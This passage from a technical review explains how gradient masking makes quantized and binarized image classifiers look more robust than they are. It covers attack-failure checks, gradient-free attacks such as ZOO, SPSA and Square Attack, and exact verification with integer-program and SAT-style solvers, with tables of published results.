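The PTQ network fails almost as badly as the original, while the QAT network seems far more robust. The QAT result is weak evidence of robustness whether the researchers transferred the images or attacked each network directly. Images created on the ordinary full-precision network and then transferred would explain the pattern, since they should fool a close copy, work less well on a separately trained network, and do little to an adversarially trained one. If the researchers attacked each network directly, the QAT result more likely reflects gradient masking, because QAT on clean images left almost no robust accuracy in Li and colleagues' tests.

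Patches seem to depend much less on shared gradients. In the same 2025 paper, an 8 by 8 LAVAN patch succeeded on 88% of images for the full-precision network, 85% for PTQ and 82% for QAT. Patches also transferred well between architectures in the 2024 study. A patch made on ResNet-20 fooled the 2-bit ResNet-56 75% of the time, slightly more often than one made on the full-precision ResNet-56.

The results on vision transformers are harder to explain. LAVAN's success rate fell from 92% to 62% when Swin-S was quantized to eight bits with PTQ, although an 8-bit PTQ network should be a close copy of the original.

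A similarity near zero can also occur because one of the gradients is zero, since software often returns 0 in that case. *David and Goliath* reports similarities of 0 between 32-bit and 8-bit networks on two datasets, and near 1 on a third. Evaluators should also report the gradients' lengths, which would show whether either gradient is zero.

To separate the effect of rounding from that of separate training, an evaluator can train a second full-precision network from a different random seed. If its gradients differ from the original's as much as the quantized network's do, the low similarity is not evidence that rounding had an effect. The evaluator can also test rounding alone with a PTQ copy of the original network, which changes the precision without retraining.

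## Checking whether the gradients misled the attack

An attack can stay within the budget, finish without an error and still miss adversarial inputs because its gradients pointed the wrong way. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show this, but some combinations of results are impossible if every attack works properly. If a quantized network keeps 60% accuracy under PGD but only 40% under an attack that doesn't use its weights, PGD must have failed on some images, because the PGD attacker has strictly more information.

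Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true vulnerability and the vulnerability the attack finds. Nobody can compute this gap exactly for a large network. But evaluators can ask whether their attack would find adversarial inputs if any existed, which is easier to answer than whether any exist.

### Comparisons with a known answer

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks for every evaluation. Each check tests for a result that must hold, or nearly always holds, when the attack works.

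| Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|
| An iterative attack fools at least as many images as a one-step attack | It can take the same step and then improve on it |
| A white-box attack fools at least as many images as a black-box attack | The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can |
| Without a budget, accuracy falls to 0% | The attacker can replace the image with one from another class |
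| A larger budget or more iterations never raises accuracy | The larger budget includes every smaller change, and a longer attack can keep the best image it has found |
| Random sampling within the budget doesn't beat a gradient attack | The effects of random changes mostly cancel |

An L∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale is a useful test short of removing the budget entirely, because it lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square. The model assigns that square to a single class, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

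Athalye and colleagues suggest randomly sampling at least 100,000 points around an image. A network can easily pass this check and still be fragile. In the linear example from the first section, a single FGSM step flips the class, but even 100,000 random samples would almost certainly include no adversarial example.

Evaluators should make these comparisons image by image as well as on average. If PGD succeeds on 600 of 1,000 images and a black-box attack succeeds on 500, the averages look normal. But if PGD failed on 120 of those 500, its gradients probably misled it on those 120 images.

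A failed check can have causes other than masked gradients. For example, PGD can do worse than FGSM because its steps are too short to reach the edge of the budget. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy every item.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators for detecting problems from the attack's own records and suggests a fix for each.

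| Indicator | When it triggers | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is entirely zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 differs from the original by at least 10% on average | Average the gradient over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial input but ends on a harmless one | Return the best input found |
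| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the target | Attack the complete target |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two checks on a small sample, such as ten images, and fixes any problem before running the full attack. The next three checks can be run only after the full attack finishes. If the attack still fails and none of them reveals a problem, the evaluator tries an attack with no perturbation budget on another small sample.

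Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong. An ensemble of networks had kept 48% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, and the indicator for incomplete optimization triggered on every image. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. For a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, the original attack had found adversarial inputs for 23% of the images but discarded them, because it returned only the last point it reached. Several fixes to the attack together lowered that network's accuracy from 67% to 9%. No indicator triggered for an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

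The indicator for unconstrained attacks did trigger on six other published robust classifiers, for at least two of the ten images tested on each. Pintor and colleagues conclude that those evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search effectively within a budget of 8/255.

Rounding can also keep some of the indicators silent:

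- The test for unavailable gradients requires every entry to be zero. A network with a floating-point shortcut has a nonzero gradient that ignores all the quantized paths.
- The test for unstable predictions changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.00002. In a small network with coarse activations, that may cross no rounding threshold, so all 100 losses are identical and the model looks perfectly stable.
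- The test for incomplete optimization assumes that a flat loss means the attack has finished. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the best loss stayed at 0.10 for three steps and then jumped to 0.31.

The squared length of a signed gradient equals its number of nonzero entries, so Gupta and Ajanthan's average length of 44 for a binary-weight network could mean either that about a fifth of the images had no gradient at all or that about 37% of the gradient entries were zero for every image. The first would suggest saturated outputs, while the second could come from clipped activations. A histogram of the share of exactly zero entries per image would distinguish the two cases. Some zeros are normal, since a ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so the evaluator should make the same histogram for the full-precision control.

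### Estimating slopes one input value at a time

Gradient-free attacks are the main independent test of a gradient attack, but rounding can defeat them too. *ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack that estimates each slope from two runs of the model. It raises and lowers one input value by a small amount h and computes

gᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h,

where f is the quantity under attack and eᵢ is 1 for input value i and 0 for all others. On ordinary networks, ZOO performs about as well as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack on which it is based.

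A single quantizer with a step of 0.25 shows how gradients can mislead an attack. Its thresholds on either side of 0.30 are 0.125 and 0.375, and the staircase has an overall slope of 1.

| x | h | Q(x + h) | Q(x − h) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.3745 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 125 |

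The estimate is zero unless a threshold lies between x − h and x + h. The threshold nearest to x = 0.30 is 0.075 away, so the estimate there is exactly zero for any smaller h. With h = 0.001, a random position has a 0.8% chance of being close enough to a threshold, and the estimate is then 125. The estimates average to the correct value, 1, over all positions, but no single estimate is useful.

In a network, each input value affects many activations, so the chance of crossing at least one threshold is higher. Suppose the first layer has 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels with weights of about 0.1, and its outputs have a quantizer step of 1/3. One input value then affects up to 1,152 activations. If h = 0.0001, each activation has about a 0.006% chance of crossing a threshold, and the chance that at least one does is about 7%. About 93% of the estimated slopes are therefore exactly zero.

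### Changing all input values at once

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which Uesato and colleagues turned into an adversarial attack, changes every input value at the same time, each in a random direction:

```
repeat:
    for i = 1 to n:
        v = +1 or −1 at random for every input value
        gᵢ = v · ( f(x′ + δv) − f(x′ − δv) ) / 2δ
    x′ = Π( x′ − α · average of g₁ … gₙ )
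```

Here f is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the attack tries to lower it. Each gᵢ is a very noisy estimate of the gradient, because it attributes the whole change in f to every input value. Averaging over many random directions reduces the noise. With 128 directions, one step takes 256 runs of the model, whereas ZOO takes 6,144 to estimate the slope of f for every input value of a CIFAR-10 image.

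Rounding usually affects SPSA less because δ can be fairly large and all the input values move together. With δ = 0.01 in the network just described, roughly 3,000 of the first layer's more than 100,000 activations would change between the two runs. The estimate reflects the trend of the loss over a small region, much like the smooth substitutes for a quantizer's slope.

SPSA can still fail when the input quantizer is coarse. On a 4-bit input, neighbouring allowed values are 17 grey levels apart, but δ = 0.01 shifts a pixel by only about 2.6 levels. The quantizer therefore rounds the black background of a handwritten digit back to black, and SPSA gets no information about those pixels. The evaluator should try several values of δ and record how often f(x′ + δv) and f(x′ − δv) are exactly equal.

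### Searching with random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate gradients. Under an L∞ budget, the attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel randomly shifted up or down by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and sets the change in each channel there to +ε or −ε. It keeps the new values only if they lower the margin between the correct class and its closest rival. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, from about 7 by 7 pixels to a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image.

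Square Attack can expose gradient masking that many runs of PGD miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a digit classifier that had been adversarially trained under an L∞ budget and attacked it under an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD left 69.2% accuracy with one random start and 36.0% with 100. A single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, now flags an evaluation if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks.

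The attack keeps only changes that strictly improve the loss, so rounding can stall it. Suppose an activation is 0.30, its next threshold is 0.375, and two different squares would each raise it by 0.05. Either square alone leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the attack discards it. Together they would raise the activation to 0.40, past the threshold, but the attack never tries the combination. It could build up such changes if it also accepted ties, where the loss stays the same. Ties are most likely with small squares and few bits, and an integer model that also rounds its output scores produces even more.

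Carlini and colleagues also recommend an attack that uses only the predicted class, such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. It needs many more model runs but doesn't depend on small differences in the model's scores. Random quantizers are a problem for all these methods, because an apparent improvement may come only from a different random draw.

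### Low-bit networks under five attacks

In 2019, Bernhard and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack matters. They trained image classifiers with one to four bits on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. FGSM, BIM and SPSA were limited to L∞ perturbations of 0.03, while Carlini-Wagner and ZOO had no limit on perturbation size. The tables show the accuracy of the full-precision and fully quantized networks.

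| CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 66% | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 76% | 73% |

| SVHN | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
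| No attack | 96% | 89% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| FGSM | 29% | 78% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| BIM | 5% | 79% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| SPSA | 1% | 40% | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| ZOO | 0% | 82% | 93% | 94% | 93% |

Weight-only quantization made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the weight-only networks kept 11% to 19% accuracy under FGSM, 6% to 8% under BIM, 5% or 6% under Carlini-Wagner and 0% under both SPSA and ZOO. On SVHN, they kept up to 40% under FGSM, compared with 29% at full precision, but at most 4% under SPSA. These results would be expected if the interference with the attacks came from rounding the activations.

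The fully binary CIFAR-10 network fails two of the checks. BIM, with 100 steps, does no better than FGSM with one, and SPSA, which doesn't use the gradient, does far better than either. Bernhard and colleagues also cite Carlini-Wagner's 11% as evidence that binary networks gain little robustness against gradient attacks, but that attack's successful changes had an average L∞ size of 0.08, well above the other attacks' budget. SPSA is the fair comparison because it had the same budget as BIM, and its result shows that at least 50 of the 66 percentage points were due to BIM's failure.

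The remaining 16% is only an upper bound, so it's unclear whether the binary network has any real advantage over the full-precision network's 0%. The same is true of the 40% on SVHN. A stronger search might find adversarial inputs for many of those images. SPSA took only 100 steps, and Bernhard and colleagues did not combine the attacks by counting an image as broken when at least one of them succeeded.

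BIM's settings may have contributed to its failure. It took 100 steps of 0.0003, which add up to exactly the budget of 0.03, so an input value could reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changed sign. Each step also moves few activations across a threshold. A test with longer steps would have been easy to add.

The 2-bit CIFAR-10 network had 87% accuracy without an attack, 83% under ZOO and 0% under SPSA. Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's failure to its gradient estimates, which are zero when no activation crosses a threshold and huge when one does. Running only ZOO would have made the network look extremely robust.

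When ZOO did succeed on the binary network, its average L2 change was only 0.10, compared with 0.78 for Carlini-Wagner. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO estimated the slope around those images better than the STE did. A simpler possible explanation is that ZOO succeeded only on images that were already close to a class boundary, while Carlini-Wagner fooled the network on nearly all images, including the difficult ones.

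### Why the attacks transferred poorly

Bernhard and colleagues also created adversarial images on one network and tested them on others. The table compares BIM attacks made directly on the quantized CIFAR-10 networks with BIM attacks transferred from the full-precision network.

| Target network and source of images | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully quantized, direct | 66% | 6% | 11% | 6% |
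| Fully quantized, transferred | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| Weight-only, direct | 7% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Weight-only, transferred | 28% | 33% | 29% | 27% |

Direct attacks are much stronger than transferred ones on every network except the fully binary one, where transferred images reduce accuracy slightly more. The difference is clearer with FGSM, where that network's accuracy is 58% on transferred images and 66% on direct ones. In the other direction, BIM images made on the fully binary network have almost no effect on the full-precision one, which keeps 88% accuracy.

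Bernhard and colleagues give quantization shift as one explanation, in which rounding maps the clean and attacked values to the same number and so removes the perturbation. This can happen to activations, for example when a quantizer rounds both 0.30 and 0.36 to 0.25. Rounding weights can have a similar effect. If weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both become 0.5, raising the first input by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 changes the original weighted sum by 0.02 but leaves the quantized sum unchanged.

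Their other explanation is gradient misalignment. The cosine similarities between the networks' input gradients were close to zero, and lowest for the fully binary network, so an attack that follows one network's gradient would move in a poor direction for another. But values near zero can still be above chance. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude, so a similarity of 0.1 would be low but well above chance.

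Neither explanation is evidence that rounding caused the poor transfer. Bernhard and colleagues trained the networks separately and had no second full-precision network for measuring how well attacks transfer without rounding. If rounded activations were the main obstacle, attacks should transfer clearly worse to the fully quantized networks than to the weight-only ones, but at two and four bits they transfer almost equally well. Only the fully binary network differs much from its weight-only counterpart, with 64% accuracy against 28%.

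Both effects also depend on the attacker using the wrong network. An attack on the quantized network can account for its thresholds and use a gradient suited to it. Poor transfer may therefore protect a device whose implementation is secret, but it is not evidence of white-box robustness.

Bernhard and colleagues used the poor transfer to build a defence from the full-precision network and the four fully quantized ones. On CIFAR-10, the defence outputs a prediction only if at least four of the five networks agree. It did so for 87% of clean images, and 90% of those predictions were correct. Of the Carlini-Wagner images made on the full-precision network, 60% were either rejected or harmless. None of the attacks targeted all five networks together, and Bernhard and colleagues accept that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how it works.

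### Masked models that pass the checks

A model can pass all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks and still appear robust only because its gradients are masked. They warned in 2018 that their list might not cover every case, but later papers often treated it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defence they examined adds learned amounts of random noise to a network's weights or activations, and its designers had reported none of the five signs.

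Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. Under PGD at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with noise in the weights. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had therefore made the network less robust, even though the first PGD result suggested the opposite. Stochastic rounding also adds random noise, so passing the five checks would be equally weak evidence for a network that uses it.

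Each check can pass on a masked model for its own reason:

- PGD can beat FGSM when both are far from the best attack. This happened with Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binary ResNet-18, on which rescaling the outputs made both attacks much stronger.
- White-box attacks can beat black-box ones because rounding or randomness defeats both. BIM beat ZOO on Bernhard and colleagues' 2-bit networks, and would have done so even with a much worse gradient.
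- Accuracy can fall as the budget grows because the random start of PGD becomes larger, as it did for some of Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks.
- Doubling the iterations can change nothing if the attack is stuck. Carlini and colleagues cite a case in which gradient descent needed a million iterations.
- An attack without a budget can reach 0% accuracy by making changes so large that even a poor gradient is good enough.

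Adding more standard attacks doesn't solve this if they share the same weakness. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied an image classifier that combines an ordinary neural network with a simulated quantum circuit. Its robustness claims raise the same problem, although it is not a quantized network. With default settings, attacks succeeded less often on it than on an ordinary network in 94 of 96 comparisons. Against 30 attacks adapted to the model, its average lead in robust accuracy shrank to between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points. An ordinary network trained with the same random input noise was equally robust, so the quantum circuit added no measurable robustness.

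A positive control gives stronger evidence about whether the attack works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) plants adversarial examples in a defended model and tests whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses them, its failure on the original model is little evidence of robustness. For a quantized network, the modified model should keep the same quantizers, because changing them may remove the obstacle to the attack that the test is meant to detect. Passing the test shows only that the attack can find the planted examples, and natural ones may be harder to find.

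The table lists the most useful next test for each symptom. An evaluator should run it on the full-precision control as well.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is entirely zero on many images | True derivative of the rounding, or saturated outputs | Use an STE, then rescale the logits |
| Many gradient entries are zero, but not all | Clipped activations or inactive ReLUs | Compare the clipped and unclipped STE |
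| PGD does no better than FGSM | Steps too short, or a misleading gradient | Use larger steps and a smoother substitute for the rounding |
| SPSA or Square Attack breaks images that PGD misses | Masked gradients | Rerun PGD on those images with other losses and substitutes |
| Transferred images do more damage than direct ones | Masked gradients | Start the direct attack from the transferred images |
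| ZOO's slopes are mostly zero, with a few huge values | h is smaller than the distance to most thresholds | Increase h or use SPSA |
| Square Attack rejects many changes because the loss is equal | Changes too small to cross a threshold | Accept ties and use larger squares |
| The attack finds an adversarial image but returns a harmless one | The code returns the last point | Save the best point at every step |
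| The same image gets different predictions on repeated runs | Random rounding | Average the gradient and the scores over new draws |
| Accuracy stays above zero without a budget | The search is stuck | Change the loss, or start from an image of another class |
| Every check passes, but the quantized model is far ahead | Real robustness, or masking that the checks miss | Plant adversarial examples and design an attack for that model |

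## Exact robustness of small quantized networks

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a verifier can compute it exactly. For each image, the verifier writes a set of constraints that can be satisfied only if some change within ε alters the predicted class. A solver then either finds such a change or proves that none exists. If the solver finishes for every image, the share of images with a proof is the exact robust accuracy.

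If the verifier runs out of time on some images, the result is a range for robust accuracy. In the earlier example, PGD failed on 440 of 1,000 images. Suppose the verifier proves 300 of these robust, finds adversarial inputs for 120 and times out on 20. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 32%.

A solver can't try every input. If each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit may change by at most one grey level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10³⁷⁴. Solvers rule out large groups of inputs at once, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network. Rounding does not make the problem fundamentally harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that for linear specifications, such as robustness under an L∞ budget, the verification problem stays in NP, the class of problems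 whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

### Solving a tiny binary network by hand

Suppose a network's activations are 0 or 1 and its weights are −1, 0 or +1. One of its neurons, h₁, outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ − 1 ≥ 0. Let ¬x₂ ("not x₂") stand for 1 − x₂. Then −x₂ equals ¬x₂ − 1, and the condition becomes

x₁ + ¬x₂ ≥ 2.

Any binary neuron reduces to a count like this. It outputs 1 if at least k of its n yes-or-no statements are true. The solver can use this constraint in both directions. Once k statements are true, the output must be 1. If the output is 0 and k − 1 statements are already true, all the others must be false.

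Let a second neuron, h₂, output 1 when x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, and let the network assign class A when h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1 and class B otherwise. For the three-pixel image (1, 0, 1), both neurons output 1, so the network assigns class A. Can an attacker change the class by flipping one pixel?

1. Class B requires h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.
2. Because h₂ = 0, both x₂ and x₃ are 0.
3. Because x₂ = 0, ¬x₂ is true. For h₁ to be 0, x₁ must then be 0.
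4. The only image in class B is therefore (0, 0, 0), which differs from the original in two pixels.

The network is robust to one flip but not to two. In a larger network, these rules eventually stop yielding new values, so the solver guesses one and works out the consequences. If they contradict each other, it adds a constraint that rules out the guesses responsible.

### Attacking with an integer program

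Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, used similar constraints to search for the strongest attack. Their integer program maximizes the target class's logit minus the predicted class's logit. Its variables are the change to each input value, the sum a that enters each neuron, and the neuron's output h, which is 0 or 1. Two inequalities connect a and h:

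a ≤ U · h and a ≥ L · (1 − h),

where L and U are lower and upper bounds on a. If a = 3, for example, h = 0 would require 3 ≤ 0, so h must be 1.

The solver first lets h take fractional values, which gives a loose estimate of the best attack, and then has to split the problem into many cases. Khalil and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons, or three to five layers of 100, on images of handwritten digits and clothing. At ε = 0.01, the solver averaged 27 seconds with two layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds with two layers of 200. At larger ε, most runs hit a 30-minute limit.

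Their faster method, IProp, works backwards one layer at a time:

1. Find the outputs of the last hidden layer that would most favour the target class.
2. Keep the neurons that already have these outputs, and choose a few others to switch.
3. Solve a small integer program for the previous layer's outputs that would produce as many of these values as possible. Among equally good solutions, prefer the one closest to the current outputs.
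4. Repeat back to the input, and find a change within ε.
5. Run the real network on the new image, and keep the change if it improves the objective.

Switching only a few neurons at a time matters because a small change to the input can rarely produce all the ideal outputs at once. Each small program takes a few seconds at most.

With three minutes per image, IProp beat iterated FGSM on nearly all networks and perturbation budgets. FGSM improved little after the first 30 seconds, and IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later. On small networks with small budgets, IProp came close to the optimum found by solving the full integer program. Its lead over gradient attacks may be partly due to a weak baseline, since this version of FGSM used the clipped STE's derivative and lacked the logit rescaling that Gupta and Ajanthan later found important for binary networks.

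Like other attacks, IProp can't prove robustness. Even solving the full program to completion determines robustness against only one target class. Khalil and colleagues targeted the runner-up class, so proving robustness would also require solving the program for the other eight classes.

### How many adversarial inputs PGD missed

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) made exact verification fast enough for whole test sets. Its solver directly handles the constraint that a neuron activates when a count reaches a threshold k, which earlier solvers had translated into many small logical clauses. Jia and Rinard also trained the networks to be easy to verify, with mostly zero weights and a penalty on large values of k. For a large digit-recognition network, the penalty cut the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, while clean accuracy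 fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell much further, from 53.91% to 35.17%.

The large network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 62,000 neurons on CIFAR-10, calculated from the layer sizes. The table compares its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with its exact robust accuracy after adversarial training at different budgets.

| Dataset and training budget | Test budget | PGD | Exact |
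|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.1 | 94.82% | 93.71% |
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.3 | 86.98% | 40.14% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.3 | 87.90% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2/255 | 38.22% | 30.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2/255 | 32.45% | 31.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8/255 | 19.60% | 4.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8/255 | 26.41% | 22.55% |

At the smaller budget on each dataset, PGD ranks the less robust network first. At ε = 0.3, its robustness estimates for the two digit networks are within a point of each other, but their true robustness differs by 37 points. Both networks had the same architecture, and PGD ran for the same number of steps on each, but the comparison was still unfair.

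PGD also misses adversarial inputs on full-precision networks. Jia and Rinard cite 2019 results by Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and others for full-precision networks with the same architectures. For the smaller architecture, the gap between PGD and exact accuracy was roughly 1 to 11 points at full precision and 4 to 14 points for the binary versions. The full-precision networks had higher exact robust accuracy at all four budgets, but the training methods differed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of precision.

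Some of the digit networks' robustness came from their input quantizer. Its step was 0.61, which put the first threshold at 0.305, and no budget in the table is large enough to push a black background pixel past that.

Jia and Rinard also compared backward passes. Each row of the next table is a separate CIFAR-10 network, trained and attacked with the same backward pass at ε = 8/255. The last column is the attack's recall, the share of correctly classified but vulnerable images on which PGD succeeded:

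recall = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − exact robust accuracy).

| Backward pass | Clean | PGD | Exact | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped STE | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% | 52% |
| Slope of tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% | 57% |
| Slope of tanh with tuned width | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% | 69% |

The PGD scores differ by about 2 points and the exact scores by 9. With the clipped STE, PGD missed almost half of the vulnerable images. Jia and Rinard chose the width at which PGD succeeded most often, and an evaluator could do the same when attacking a finished model. Part of the improvement in the table comes from training, but switching from the clipped STE to the slope of tanh raised attack success from 19.82% to 23.25% on a single small network.

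### Robustness between six and ten bits

Neurons quantized to more than one bit multiply, add, shift and clip integers. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, encoded these operations bit by bit, so the solver works with the same integers the hardware would compute.

Giacobbe and colleagues showed that robustness need not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits by building a tiny network that is robust with one or three bits after the binary point but vulnerable with two. This can happen because adding bits can move a rounded value back and forth across a decision threshold. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one bit after the binary point, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. A classifier that chooses class A for values above 0.3 would therefore choose A with one or three bits and B with two.

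They then applied PTQ to a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The L∞ budget was one grey level for some images and two for others. The table covers the 244 images for which every method finished. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Correctly classified but vulnerable images | Of these, missed by iterated FGSM |
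|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 9 | 3 |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 13 | 4 |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 10 | 0 |

Robust accuracy rises with precision here mainly because clean accuracy also rises. The number of vulnerable images has no clear trend and is too small to rank the bit-widths. Individual images do show the irregular pattern. Some were safe at seven bits but vulnerable at nine and ten. Iterated FGSM missed between a quarter and a third of the vulnerable images at six to nine bits, and none at ten.

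A proof of robustness for the real-valued network did not always hold for its quantized copy. On 25% of the images, the real-valued network was robust and the 6-bit one was not. The 6-bit network misclassified most of these images even without an attack. The share fell to 2.9% at eight bits and to 0.4%, or one image, at ten bits. On one other image, the 10-bit network was robust and the real-valued one was not.

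The median solving time rose from 18 minutes per image at six bits to almost nine hours at ten. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons. At six bits they proved 99% of the tested images robust, but at seven bits and above every run timed out.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent verifiers can handle networks that are harder to verify, though not necessarily larger. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, verified binarized digit classifiers with up to 1,100 hidden neurons in four layers. These networks are far smaller than Jia and Rinard's CIFAR-10 network but, unlike it, were not specially trained to be easy to verify.

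Kim and Luedtke first identify neurons whose output cannot change within the budget, then pairs of neurons that cannot produce certain combinations of outputs. Adding these facts to the integer program leaves the solver far fewer cases to check. They mostly used an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. With an hour per image, they proved their largest network robust up to an average budget of 3.88, enough to turn three black pixels white. The older approach, with a separate program for each wrong class, reached 0.64.

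*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact encoding for multi-bit activations that represents a 16-level quantizer with four binary variables instead of 16. The paper's larger digit network used piecewise-linear activations, so its results are little evidence of how the encoding performs on quantized networks. Binary networks that keep some layers in floating point need a method that handles both kinds of layer, such as the one in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

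Verifiers can also have bugs. An evaluator can easily check a claimed adversarial input by running the network on it, as the organizers of VNN-COMP 2025 did (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A claim that no such input exists is harder to check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, therefore made their solver output a proof for a separate, formally verified program to check. This program confirmed 124 of 125 robust cases on a benchmark of binary networks. Building it also exposed a bug that had made the solver draw false conclusions.

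### Calibrating an attack on a small model

Most networks that people deploy are still too large for exact verification. An evaluator can instead use a verifier to measure how much an attack misses on a small model, before relying on that attack for a large one:

```
train a small model with the same quantizers, bit-width and training recipe
for each ε:
    run the planned attack and the verifier on the same images
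    recall = vulnerable images the attack broke / all vulnerable images
study the images that only the verifier broke, and improve the attack
measure recall again on new images
```

The evaluator should exclude images that the model misclassifies without an attack, since they would inflate recall. The evaluator should also repeat the procedure on a small full-precision network as a control. If recall is 95% on the control and 60% on the quantized model, the attack will make quantization look better for robustness than it is.

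Adversarial examples found by a verifier occur naturally, unlike planted ones. They also help diagnose why PGD fails. If PGD succeeds when it starts near one of them but fails from its usual starting points, the search is probably getting stuck before it reaches the example.

High recall on a small network does not guarantee high recall on a large one, because gradient masking can grow with width, as it did in Galloway and colleagues' binary networks. Networks trained for easy verification also have unusually sparse weights, which may make them easier or harder to attack than ordinary ones. If the verifier times out on some images, the measured recall excludes those images, which may be the hardest cases.

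An evaluator also cannot use the recall measured on one network to correct another network's score. At ε = 0.3, PGD's recall was 18% on Jia and Rinard's large digit network trained at ε = 0.1, and 45% on the one trained at ε = 0.3. Correcting the second network's score with the 18% figure would put its robust accuracy at about 50%, but the exact value is 77.59%.

A proof also covers only the arithmetic that the evaluator encoded. Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding drops the fraction after each sum. A chip that rounds to the nearest integer computes a slightly different function, so the proof may not hold for it.

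## Testing the integer model that runs on the device

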